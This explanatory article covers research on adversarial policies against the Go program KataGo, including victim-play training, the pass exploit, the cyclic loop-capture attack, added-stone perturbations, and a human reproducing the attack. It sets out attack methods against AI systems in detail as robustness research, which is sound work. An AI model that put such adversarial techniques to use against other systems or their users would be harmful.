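# Adversarial strategies that beat superhuman Go programs, and what they show about gaps in self-play training

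## How does a self-play Go program learn, and how strong has KataGo become?

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu, its creator and main developer, released it in 2019. It is the strongest freely available Go program, and professionals and amateurs use it to practice and to check their games. KataGo learned by self-play, which means it generated its own training data by playing against itself. After tens of millions of these games, it plays well above the level of any human.

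In 2022 and 2023, researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported that these programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat them. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defenses for a Go program, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Understanding these results requires some knowledge of Go, how self-play training works, and how strong KataGo is when its opponent isn't trying to trick it.

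### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Diagonal contact does not count. A group with no liberties is captured and comes off the board. A group with exactly one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

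A small corner position shows how this works. The columns are lettered A, B, C from the left edge and the rows are numbered from the bottom, so A1 is the corner point. Black's five stones at A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1 form one group that walls off three empty points along the edge, A1, B1 and C1. White has safe stones at A3, B3, C3, D3, E2 and E1, which fill every point next to the group on the outside, so Black's only liberties are the three points inside.

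Whether the group survives depends on who plays B1. If Black does, the inside splits into two separate empty points, A1 and C1. Go players call enclosed points like these eyes. To capture the group, White would have to fill both eyes, but a white stone in either one would have no liberty of its own and would be removed immediately. A group with two eyes is alive for the rest of the game, even if its owner never adds another stone to it.

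If White gets to B1 first, Black can no longer make two eyes. White can follow up at A1, which puts the black group in atari. Black can escape briefly by playing C1 and capturing the two white stones, but White then plays B1 again and puts Black back in atari. Black can capture that stone by playing A1, but White then returns to B1 and captures the whole group. Strong players rarely play this out because they can see that the group is dead. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, which groups will live or die.

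In a ko, one player captures a single stone, and the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone, restoring the earlier position. The players could repeat this forever, so most rule sets prevent it with a superko rule. Tseng and colleagues explain that positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the board, while situational superko forbids it only if the same player would also be next to move.

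A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Passing can be the best move even when empty points remain. In a seki, for example, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones.

Wang and colleagues scored games with a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal rule set that suits computers. Each player gets one point for every stone on the board and one for every empty intersection in a region that borders only that player's stones. White gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves out this step, which is its main difference from scoring between humans. A hopeless stone that nobody has captured therefore still counts for its owner and keeps the opponent from scoring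 the empty region next to it.

KataGo's version of the rules makes one exception by removing enemy stones inside pass-alive groups before counting. A pass-alive group is one that the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed on every turn, such as Black's two-eyed group in the corner. KataGo trained on many rule sets, and the network received the rules in force as part of its input. Wang and colleagues' version was at least as common in training as any other.

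### The training loop

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs for use in play. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. The network also makes other predictions, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. These speed up training, but KataGo does not use them to choose moves.

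The network alone can play a decent game by picking moves from its policy head. To play better, the program adds Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The search starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored, favouring those that have led to good evaluations so far and those that the policy head rates highly but the search has not tried much. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates that position. The program then includes the evaluation in the average value of every position along the path.

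Each such step is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. One visit means no search at all, just the raw output of the network. (Some of the estimates below count playouts, which for present purposes are the same thing.) At the end, the program chooses its move according to where the visits went. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits that went to move $a$, the probability of playing $a$ is

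$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that controls randomness. With $\tau = 1$ the probabilities match the shares of visits, and as $\tau$ gets close to zero the program almost always plays the most visited move.

Training turns this search into a better network:

1. The current network, with search, plays both sides of a large number of games.
2. For each position used in training, the program stores how the search spread its visits and who went on to win the game.
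3. Training adjusts the policy head so that its probabilities move towards the search result, and adjusts the value head so that it predicts the winner more accurately.
4. The updated network generates the next batch of games.

Suppose the policy head gives one move a probability of 60% and another 20%, and the search finds that the first loses a group while the second saves it. If 70% of the visits end up on the second move, training pushes its probability up towards 70%. In simplified form, with $p(a)$ for the policy head's probability, $v$ for the value head's estimate, and $z$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the training process reduces

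$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;-\; \big[z \log v + (1-z)\log(1-v)\big].$$

The policy term of the training loss is large when the policy head's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the value term is large when the value head gives a high probability to the wrong winner. Search usually finds slightly better moves than the raw policy, so the network improves by imitating it, which makes the next search stronger. The game results provide a check that doesn't depend on the network's own evaluations. If the network wrongly evaluates a group as alive, the group will sometimes die, and the value head can learn from the lost game.

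That last point holds only if such groups appear in the games. In the basic recipe, both players use the same network and the same search, so the training data consists of positions that this style of play tends to reach. KataGo's training adds some variety by changing the rules and the komi, giving one side a handicap in some games, and branching some games off from others, but the opponent is still KataGo.

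### The scale of KataGo's training

The network that Wang and colleagues first attacked was the strongest one with a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that it was trained on 56.6 million self-play games. Wu told them that search per move also grew over the years. Early self-play used 600 visits for a full search and 100 for a smaller one, and the later training, which ran on volunteers' computers, used 1,500 and 250.

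The amount of computing used in training is harder to establish, and the two papers give different figures. Wang and colleagues estimate at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, each being one day of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. They took the 6,730 GPU-days listed in KataGo's documentation for an earlier training run and scaled that figure up in proportion to the amount of training data, which had more than doubled since. They call the result a lower bound because they expect the later data to have taken more computing per position, with larger networks and deeper searches. Tseng and colleagues use 21,681 GPU-days for the same network.

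The difference between the two figures matters because both papers report the computing power used to train an attacker as a share of that used to train the victim. The strongest attacker from 2023 took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, which is 14% of KataGo's training by the first figure and about 10% by the second.

Training has continued since then, and by July 2026 volunteers had contributed 95.3 million training games to the run that began in November 2020, according to KataGo's public training site. Contributors have also trained new, larger networks, one of which held the top rating on the site.

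### What "superhuman" rests on

Nobody has sat KataGo down for a long series of level games against the world's best players. The claim that it is superhuman comes mostly from a chain of comparisons between programs, expressed in Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a single number for a player's strength. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

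so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven.

Wang and colleagues start their estimate of KataGo's rating with ELF OpenGo, an older open-source program. With 80,000 visits per move, it had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. From this, Wang and colleagues inferred that it would beat the best living human at least nine times out of ten. The top human rating was then 3,845, so they put ELF OpenGo at 4,245 or more. A later version was about 150 points stronger, at 4,395. The best network from the original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits, and Wang and colleagues gave it the same 4,395 rating at 80,000 visits.

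They then worked downwards. Cutting the older KataGo network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points. The newer network, the one they planned to attack, won 27 out of 3,200 games when it played without search against the older one at 1,600 visits, which implies a further gap of about 823 points. Subtracting both leaves 2,738, roughly the level of a weak professional. Adding search to the newer network brings it back up:

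| Player | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Attacked KataGo network, no search | 2,738 |
| Same network, 8 playouts per move | 3,063 |
| Top-rated human at the time | 3,845 |
| Same network, 512 playouts per move | 4,500 |

By this estimate, the network becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 playouts per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for a stronger KataGo network from December 2023. Both are small amounts of search compared with the thousands of visits per move that KataGo had in many experiments against it.

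Some steps in this estimate are less certain than others. Winning 20 games out of 20 establishes, with 95% confidence, only a win rate of at least about 83% against those four professionals, so the assumption of 90% against the best human is a judgement call. Results from KGS, an online Go server, partly check the estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. Versions that played there without search ranked among the top 100 or so European players, which fits the estimate reasonably well. Wang and colleagues warn that people on such servers play less carefully than in tournaments, and that some of them cheat.

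The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. A single number per player cannot represent a situation like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's public ratings have a similar limitation. They come from about two million games between KataGo networks and, according to the project's site, may be mildly inflated for that reason. The assumption is probably fine most of the time, because a player who is better at Go in general will be better against nearly everyone. But an Elo rating summarizes results against ordinary opponents, and is a poor guide to how a program will do against an opponent built to exploit it.

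### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

A three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 gave a more direct measure of KataGo's strength. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) described this as the first series win by a human over such a program.

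The conditions favored Shin. He had a two-stone handicap, starting with two black stones already on the board. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) valued this head start at around 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Even so, KataGo won the first game, and Shin won the second by only 4.5 points.

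Shin won by playing good, careful Go. In the second game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that used up much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points without a big middle-game fight (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

These three games give a rough sense of KataGo's margin over humans in ordinary play. With two stones and far more time to think, the best human in the world can compete with KataGo and sometimes win. Three games are a small sample, though, and they do not test the Elo estimates directly, since Shin never played KataGo on even terms. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, similarly recalls losing to Go programs even with a two-stone handicap. He also recalls barely winning a game in which the program had 20 seconds per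 move and he had unlimited time.

### Why easy weaknesses are surprising

The programs that beat KataGo in 2022 and 2023 won without a handicap, even though they did not play good Go. They followed an adversarial policy. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an adversarial policy wins by leading a particular opponent into blunders, with little or no general skill. The program that follows it is called the adversary, and the program under attack, whose network stays fixed throughout, is called the victim. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

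Wang and colleagues distinguish an adversarial policy from a stronger Go player by looking for a failure of transitivity. Their adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong humans, but human amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary were simply better at Go than KataGo, it would not lose to amateurs.

KataGo may have coverage gaps, which are classes of situations that come up so rarely in training that the program never learns to handle them. Self-play could easily produce one. If KataGo's own style of play almost never leads to a certain shape, the training data will contain almost no examples of it, and nothing will correct the network's misjudgements about it. Those misjudgements need not affect KataGo's usual games, so its rating could keep rising with the gap still there. Evidence is needed to tell whether this is what went wrong, or whether KataGo saw enough examples and learned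 the wrong thing from them.

Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and no program can play all of them perfectly, so some weaknesses were bound to exist. But researchers had reason to doubt that any would be easy to find. Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. An attacker can only make legal moves, which gives them far less freedom than someone who can feed arbitrary images or text to a model. Tseng and colleagues add that Go is a contest by nature, so there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. In some other areas of machine learning, making a system harder to fool reduces its accuracy on normal inputs.

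A program that plays itself millions of times always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, so Wang and colleagues expected that training would already have found and fixed any exploit that was easy to discover. KataGo had also been in public use for more than three years, with professionals studying its play, and they knew of nobody who had used these weaknesses before. Their adversarial programs found them using between a tenth and a seventh of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

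## How were strategies that beat KataGo found?

The method behind these attacks was first used on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took programs that had learned simple physical games by self-play, froze them, and trained new opponents solely to beat them. Four of these researchers later worked on the attack on KataGo.

### Earlier attacks on frozen opponents

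In one of these games, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid figures face each other, and one has to run past the other to a finish line. The victims across all the games had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each new opponent trained for 20 million. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, but it won 86% of its games against the runner. A normal blocker, which stood and tried to block the runner's path, won 47%.

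To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner's network a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real position. The runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. This showed that the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly ever by physically blocking it. Looking strange was not enough, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game.

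Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. In ordinary self-play the opponent keeps changing. A frozen opponent is just part of the environment, and the attacker can use standard reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to look for whatever works against it. The ideal solution is a best response, the strategy that does better than any other against that one victim. Its gain defines the victim's exploitability. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against victim $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the result when both sides play perfectly, the exploitability of $\pi$ is

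$$\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v^*.$$

Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, but any opponent that researchers train gives a lower bound on it, since the best response must do at least as well.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, applied this idea to a replica of AlphaZero. They first tested their method on games small enough to compute the exact best response, including a simplified form of poker, and it usually achieved at least 95% of the possible gain. In Go, their program used AlphaZero's policy head to predict AlphaZero's replies. When it trained directly against AlphaZero at 800 search steps per move, it won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. The version that was harder to exploit was the weaker player, winning only 23% of the games between the two.

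The attack improved greatly when the attacking program trained first against AlphaZero limited to a single search step, and then against versions with more steps, up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as 90% without search and 65% at 800 steps. They also tried to estimate the strength of this AlphaZero, which was difficult because it is proprietary and had never played a human. Their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human, so it remained unclear whether anyone had beaten a superhuman program this way.

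### Training an adversary against KataGo

The KataGo project began when Michael Dennis, who had also worked on the humanoid attacks, constructed a board position that caused trouble for KataGo. This led the team to look for an attack that would work in complete games.

The attackers used gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs but did not use its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This restriction was voluntary, since KataGo's weights are public. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program but can't inspect its weights has the same access.

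Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method and changed who plays whom. They call the result victim-play:

1. The adversary, using search, plays many games against the frozen victim.
2. The training process keeps only the positions in which it was the adversary's turn. The aim is to exploit the victim, and learning from the victim's moves would teach the adversary to imitate it.
3. Training updates the adversary's network from these positions, as in self-play.
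4. Once the adversary wins a set share of its games, a stronger version of the victim takes over and the process continues.

Wang and colleagues also changed the search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because the opponent is the same program. An adversary plays against a different program, so their adversarial tree search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.

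In the sampled variant, the search treats the two players differently. Where the adversary is to move at position $x$, it goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $p(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions explored so far. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. KataGo's own search follows the same rule, but at the opponent's turns it looks for the opponent's strongest reply, while the sampled variant draws a reply at random from the victim's policy head. The averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there.

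Suppose the adversary is considering a risky move. One reply refutes it and leaves the adversary with a 5% chance of winning, while any other reply leaves it with 95%. An ordinary search soon settles on the refutation and values the move at close to 5%. If the victim's policy head gives the refutation a probability of only 10%, the adversarial search values the same move at

$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 95\% = 86\%.$$

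The adversary will then play a move that is bad against a good player, because it is likely to work against this one.

Sampling from the policy head accurately models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. The recursive variant corrects this by running the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation per move by the victim's number of visits, or about 4,000 times for a victim that uses 4,096. Wang and colleagues trained their main adversaries with the sampled variant and used the recursive one mostly for comparison.

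The adversary's network is small, and evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest victim's network needs. It starts from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken the rule about access. Wang and colleagues thought a random start would also encourage the search for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better Go player.

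A random player, however, loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's additional training targets, such as predicting who will own each point, let the adversary learn something about Go even from lost games. The adversary also trained against a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, or saved versions of the network, from throughout its training. The first attack started against a checkpoint from around a quarter of the way through and used six in all, moving to the next each time the adversary won more than half its games.

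### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest checkpoint playing without search. It had played about 92,000 games and trained for 20.4 V100 GPU-days, which is 0.13% of the compute Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo.

The adversary's strategy made little sense as Go. It took one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the much larger area KataGo controlled. A human would consider those stones dead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo then passed before it had finished securing its territory, and the adversary passed in turn, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones kept the empty points around them from counting for KataGo. KataGo's groups there were not yet pass-alive, so the exception for dead stones inside pass-alive groups did not apply. The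 adversary's corner contained no enemy stones, so it counted in full.

KataGo's network predicted a win even when it was about to lose. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it did not pass. In all 250, its value head gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The outcome was predictable, since the adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, and it won 98.8% of the games.

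Wang and colleagues also tested hand-written strategies to see whether the adversary had learned anything complicated. One placed stones at random around the outer edge of the board. It won 45% of games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of White's 6.5-point komi, and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned something better than random placement. KataGo's losses to the random strategy still show that it clearly has a problem with passing.

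Even a little search protected KataGo from the pass attack. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only about 15% of games to an adversary using the sampled search. The recursive search raised the loss rate to 88%, but the rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack stopped working at 32 visits or more. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, so the pass attack had not beaten a superhuman player.

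### Did KataGo really lose?

Some critics also doubted that these were real losses. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues argued that players normally apply Tromp-Taylor scoring only after capturing all the dead stones, and that the adversary still loses to KataGo if the board is judged realistically. One commenter in a Reddit discussion started by xutw21 suspected that the attack exploited the documentation and implementation of the rules more than the model itself, since a human could easily copy it.

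Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Its optional setting for passing earlier, a convenience for human opponents, was off. Most of the games used a command that runs matches between KataGo programs and doesn't support such features. David Wu estimated that games under these exact rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting rules that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack.

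In the thread *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter softened a similar objection after learning which rules KataGo had trained on. The commenter still held that these were not the normal rules humans use, but accepted that they were closer to human rules than plain Tromp-Taylor rules are.

The critics were right that two human players would have agreed on a win for KataGo. A person who passed in the same position would have misjudged only the scoring, and the pass attack gave little reason to think that KataGo misread the stones either. But KataGo's evaluation was still a real error, because the network receives the rules as part of its input and was almost certain of a win that those rules did not give it.

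To block this attack, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise have filled in its own liberties while waiting for the game to end. The pass adversary lost every game against the modified program, which was only slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play. The modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

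The new rule created a weakness. In a seki the right choice may be to pass, and the modified program often couldn't. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified one plays into the seki, loses its stones there, and loses the game by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. It learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to the original KataGo. They therefore had to check that any later success against the modified program didn't only exploit the modification.

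### The cyclic adversary

With the passing rule in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack from scratch, using a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. The first victim was a very early KataGo checkpoint whose network was as small as the adversary's. Ten stronger checkpoints followed, up to the strongest, and all of these victims played without search. The remaining stages kept the strongest network and increased its search from two visits per move to 131,072. To advance, the adversary had to win more than half its games against victims without search and more than 75% against victims with search.

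The resulting cyclic adversary used a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the modified KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, well into the superhuman range, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%.

It did slightly better against KataGo without the passing rule, winning all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search and 97.3% of another 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. So it was not exploiting the rule, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that none of its wins came from the old passing trick. There is also much less room to dispute the scoring. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that under the passing rule, games usually continued until every point on the board belonged to a pass-alive group or its territory. The stones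 that decided the game had been captured some time before that.

In the website's sample games at 4,096 visits, the adversary mostly wins by more than 100 points, but its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Wang and colleagues explain that it either captures a huge group or gives up almost everything in a failed attempt to do so, which is not how a generally strong player wins or loses.

The second attack cost about a hundred times as much as the first:

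| Adversary | V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Victim | Games won |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Pass | 20.4 | 0.13% | No search | 99.9% |
| Cyclic, early checkpoint | 749.6 | 4.7% | Passing rule, 4,096 visits | 64.6% |
| Cyclic, later checkpoint | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | Passing rule, 4,096 visits | 94% |
| Cyclic, strongest checkpoint | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | Passing rule, 4,096 visits | 95.7% |

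The shares use the lower of the two estimates of KataGo's training. The adversary was already winning 94% of games after a little over half its training, and the rest of the training raised its win rate against this victim by less than two percentage points. The later training was against opponents that used far more search, and the final adversary won most of its games even against KataGo at ten million visits per move.

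The cyclic adversary played about 1.01 million training games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training. It used a larger fraction of KataGo's training compute because the victim's search had to run in every game, with up to 131,072 visits per move by the end of the curriculum.

The adversary needed only a simple search of its own. The sampled variant won even though it models the victim as playing without search, which was wrong for most of these opponents. The recursive variant did no better in tests with up to 128 victim visits, although it had helped an earlier, weaker checkpoint of the same adversary. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and seemed to do slightly worse with more.

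KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it trained. An attack that beat the earliest checkpoint in the curriculum did not transfer well to later ones, so the adversary could not learn one attack at the start and use it through all 28 stages. The final attack worked on some intermediate checkpoints but did poorly against the earliest.

### Attacks that change the position

Around the same time, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo without training an opponent. They took positions from existing game records, added one or two meaningless stones, and looked for cases where KataGo then made an obvious mistake. This resembles adversarial examples in image recognition, where a small change that should not matter makes a network misclassify a picture.

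Defining a stone that doesn't matter is difficult. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 search steps to evaluate positions. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed this estimate of the winning chances by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass, and they considered only stones inside territory that one side already held. They then looked for positions in which the program under test chose a good move before the stones were added, but afterwards chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. Each game had about 600,000 possible altered positions on average. To keep the search manageable, they worked backwards from the end of the game and used a quick test to discard more than 99% of the candidates before running the 800-step search.

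By adding two stones to the board, the researchers could make KataGo's network, without search, choose a losing move at some point in 92% of the games they tried. They then gave KataGo 50 search steps per move and tested it on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself. In the paper's detailed results, KataGo chose a losing move in 68% of these games and badly misjudged the winning chances in 58%, but the paper's summary gives 58% for losing moves. The two figures for losing moves differ by only two games, and neither is very precise with a sample of 19.

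Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. In 90% of cases, they could quickly see that the added stones were meaningless. They also recognised all the bad moves that the raw networks chose, but only 70% of those chosen with search, which were subtler.

Many of the errors seem to come from the order of the moves. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves, the two-stone attack's success rate against the raw network fell from 100% to 89%, and the one-stone attack's fell from 84% to 58%.

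Wang and colleagues considered this kind of attack unrealistic. The added stones become part of the move history, so the network's input shows that it has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could decide where KataGo puts its stones would also have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find positions KataGo mishandled but had no systematic way to steer a game into them. The cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and must reach the positions it exploits through its own legal moves, while KataGo chooses every reply.

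## What happens on the board, and can people do it too?

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a very strong amateur player (6 dan), analysed a typical win by the cyclic adversary. Amateur ranks in Go run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. In this game, a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White. KataGo played Black with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, and lost by 83.5 points after 298 moves, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

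### One game, from the opening to the capture

The adversary played badly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage in the same position.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four. The name normally refers to a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two block. Players consider such a group dead because the block is too compact to divide into two eyes. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues saw both habits in many of its games. They suspect that the low moves help later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer when the adversary plays there.

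A dead group usually stays on the board, but it is dead only as long as the stones around it are safe. If the opponent cuts those stones off and they can't make two eyes, the two groups are in a capturing race, and the first to run out of liberties is captured.

The adversary started to prepare such a race at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones in the top left. These now formed a closed loop, with white stones inside and outside it and no connection to Black's other groups. To capture the loop, White has to fill its liberties on both sides. Black can usually escape by connecting to another group, capturing some of the surrounding stones, or making two eyes.

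KataGo's last chance to save the loop came at move 189. A simple move would have saved it and won the game by a huge margin, but KataGo played elsewhere. Pelrine thought that any human of KataGo's usual strength would easily find that move, and that someone who had been playing for only a few months might find it too. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black was too far behind to recover.

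In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimates that large loops like this occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, not counting loops that are already safe for other reasons. Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts some of a loop's liberties more than once. Loops also need space, and the adversary, which trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, built them and won only on boards of at least 12×12.

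### KataGo's confidence during the game

In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the loop.

The collapse isn't always so clean. In another game, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits, and its estimate changed several times during a ko fight:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
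|---:|---:|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. KataGo's estimated chance of winning sometimes fell in response to the danger, but a few moves later it returned to near certainty. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In each, it had built a loop, or a loop with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the group. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's search predicted the replies of a KataGo that doesn't search. It predicted that KataGo would leave the loop undefended, so the adversary delayed the capture, and KataGo defended. The adversary may also misjudge loops itself,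 or be too weak at Go to complete the capture.

In the other six games, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the loop to another group. Wang and colleagues point out that most of these moves also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a game with a big lead, so KataGo may have saved the group without detecting the threat.

### How the attack developed during training

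The adversary started using loops only later in its training. An expert on the team reviewed its games at intervals of about a tenth of the training, five against each of four versions of KataGo each time. Whenever KataGo lost, it was because it had misjudged an important capture, never just because it had played too cautiously.

Early in training, the adversary did well only against the earliest checkpoint in its curriculum. The reviewer found no consistent plan in these wins. That checkpoint, playing without search, often miscounted liberties in all sorts of positions, and the adversary exploited these mistakes wherever they occurred.

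After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating KataGo's strongest network without search. It typically gave up most of the board and let KataGo build one very large group with few liberties. It left many kos and single stones in atari around that group. KataGo often made the final mistake by filling one of the group's last two liberties to make sure that two parts of it stayed connected. This left the whole group in atari, and the adversary captured it. The captured group was sometimes a loop, but more often it wasn't.

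This version of the attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also worked less and less well against the early checkpoint, even though the checkpoint was a much weaker player. The reviewer thinks the early checkpoint survived because, like a beginner, it played defensive moves when far ahead, whether or not it needed them. The stones in atari gave it many easy captures, and some of these happened to rescue the large group.

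From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked loops, but until nearly 500 million steps it still struggled against a KataGo that used search. According to the reviewer, KataGo could often save its group until just before the capture, so even a modest search could find the escape in time. Later attacks made the capture unavoidable several moves in advance.

### People learn the attack

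Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games, and then used it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. Build a small group where the program will surround it, and let or lure the program into forming a loop around it.
2. Surround the loop.
3. Make the capture certain before the program reacts to the danger.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

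In one game, Pelrine used this plan as White against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move. The inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the loop. KataGo completed the loop and went wrong only later, when it failed to protect the loop. White had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that area.

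Pelrine's longest series was on KGS, the online Go server, against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers. It was the strongest bot available there at the time, and Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Only the fourth step failed in the game Pelrine lost. The attack still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to FAR AI's *Human games*.

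Pelrine also gave the same bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. A professional who received nine stones would be almost certain to beat any human or program. In Shin Jin-seo's match, by comparison, the human received the extra stones. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's ring around the loop had many weaknesses, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones. It did neither, so the attack evidently doesn't need precise play.

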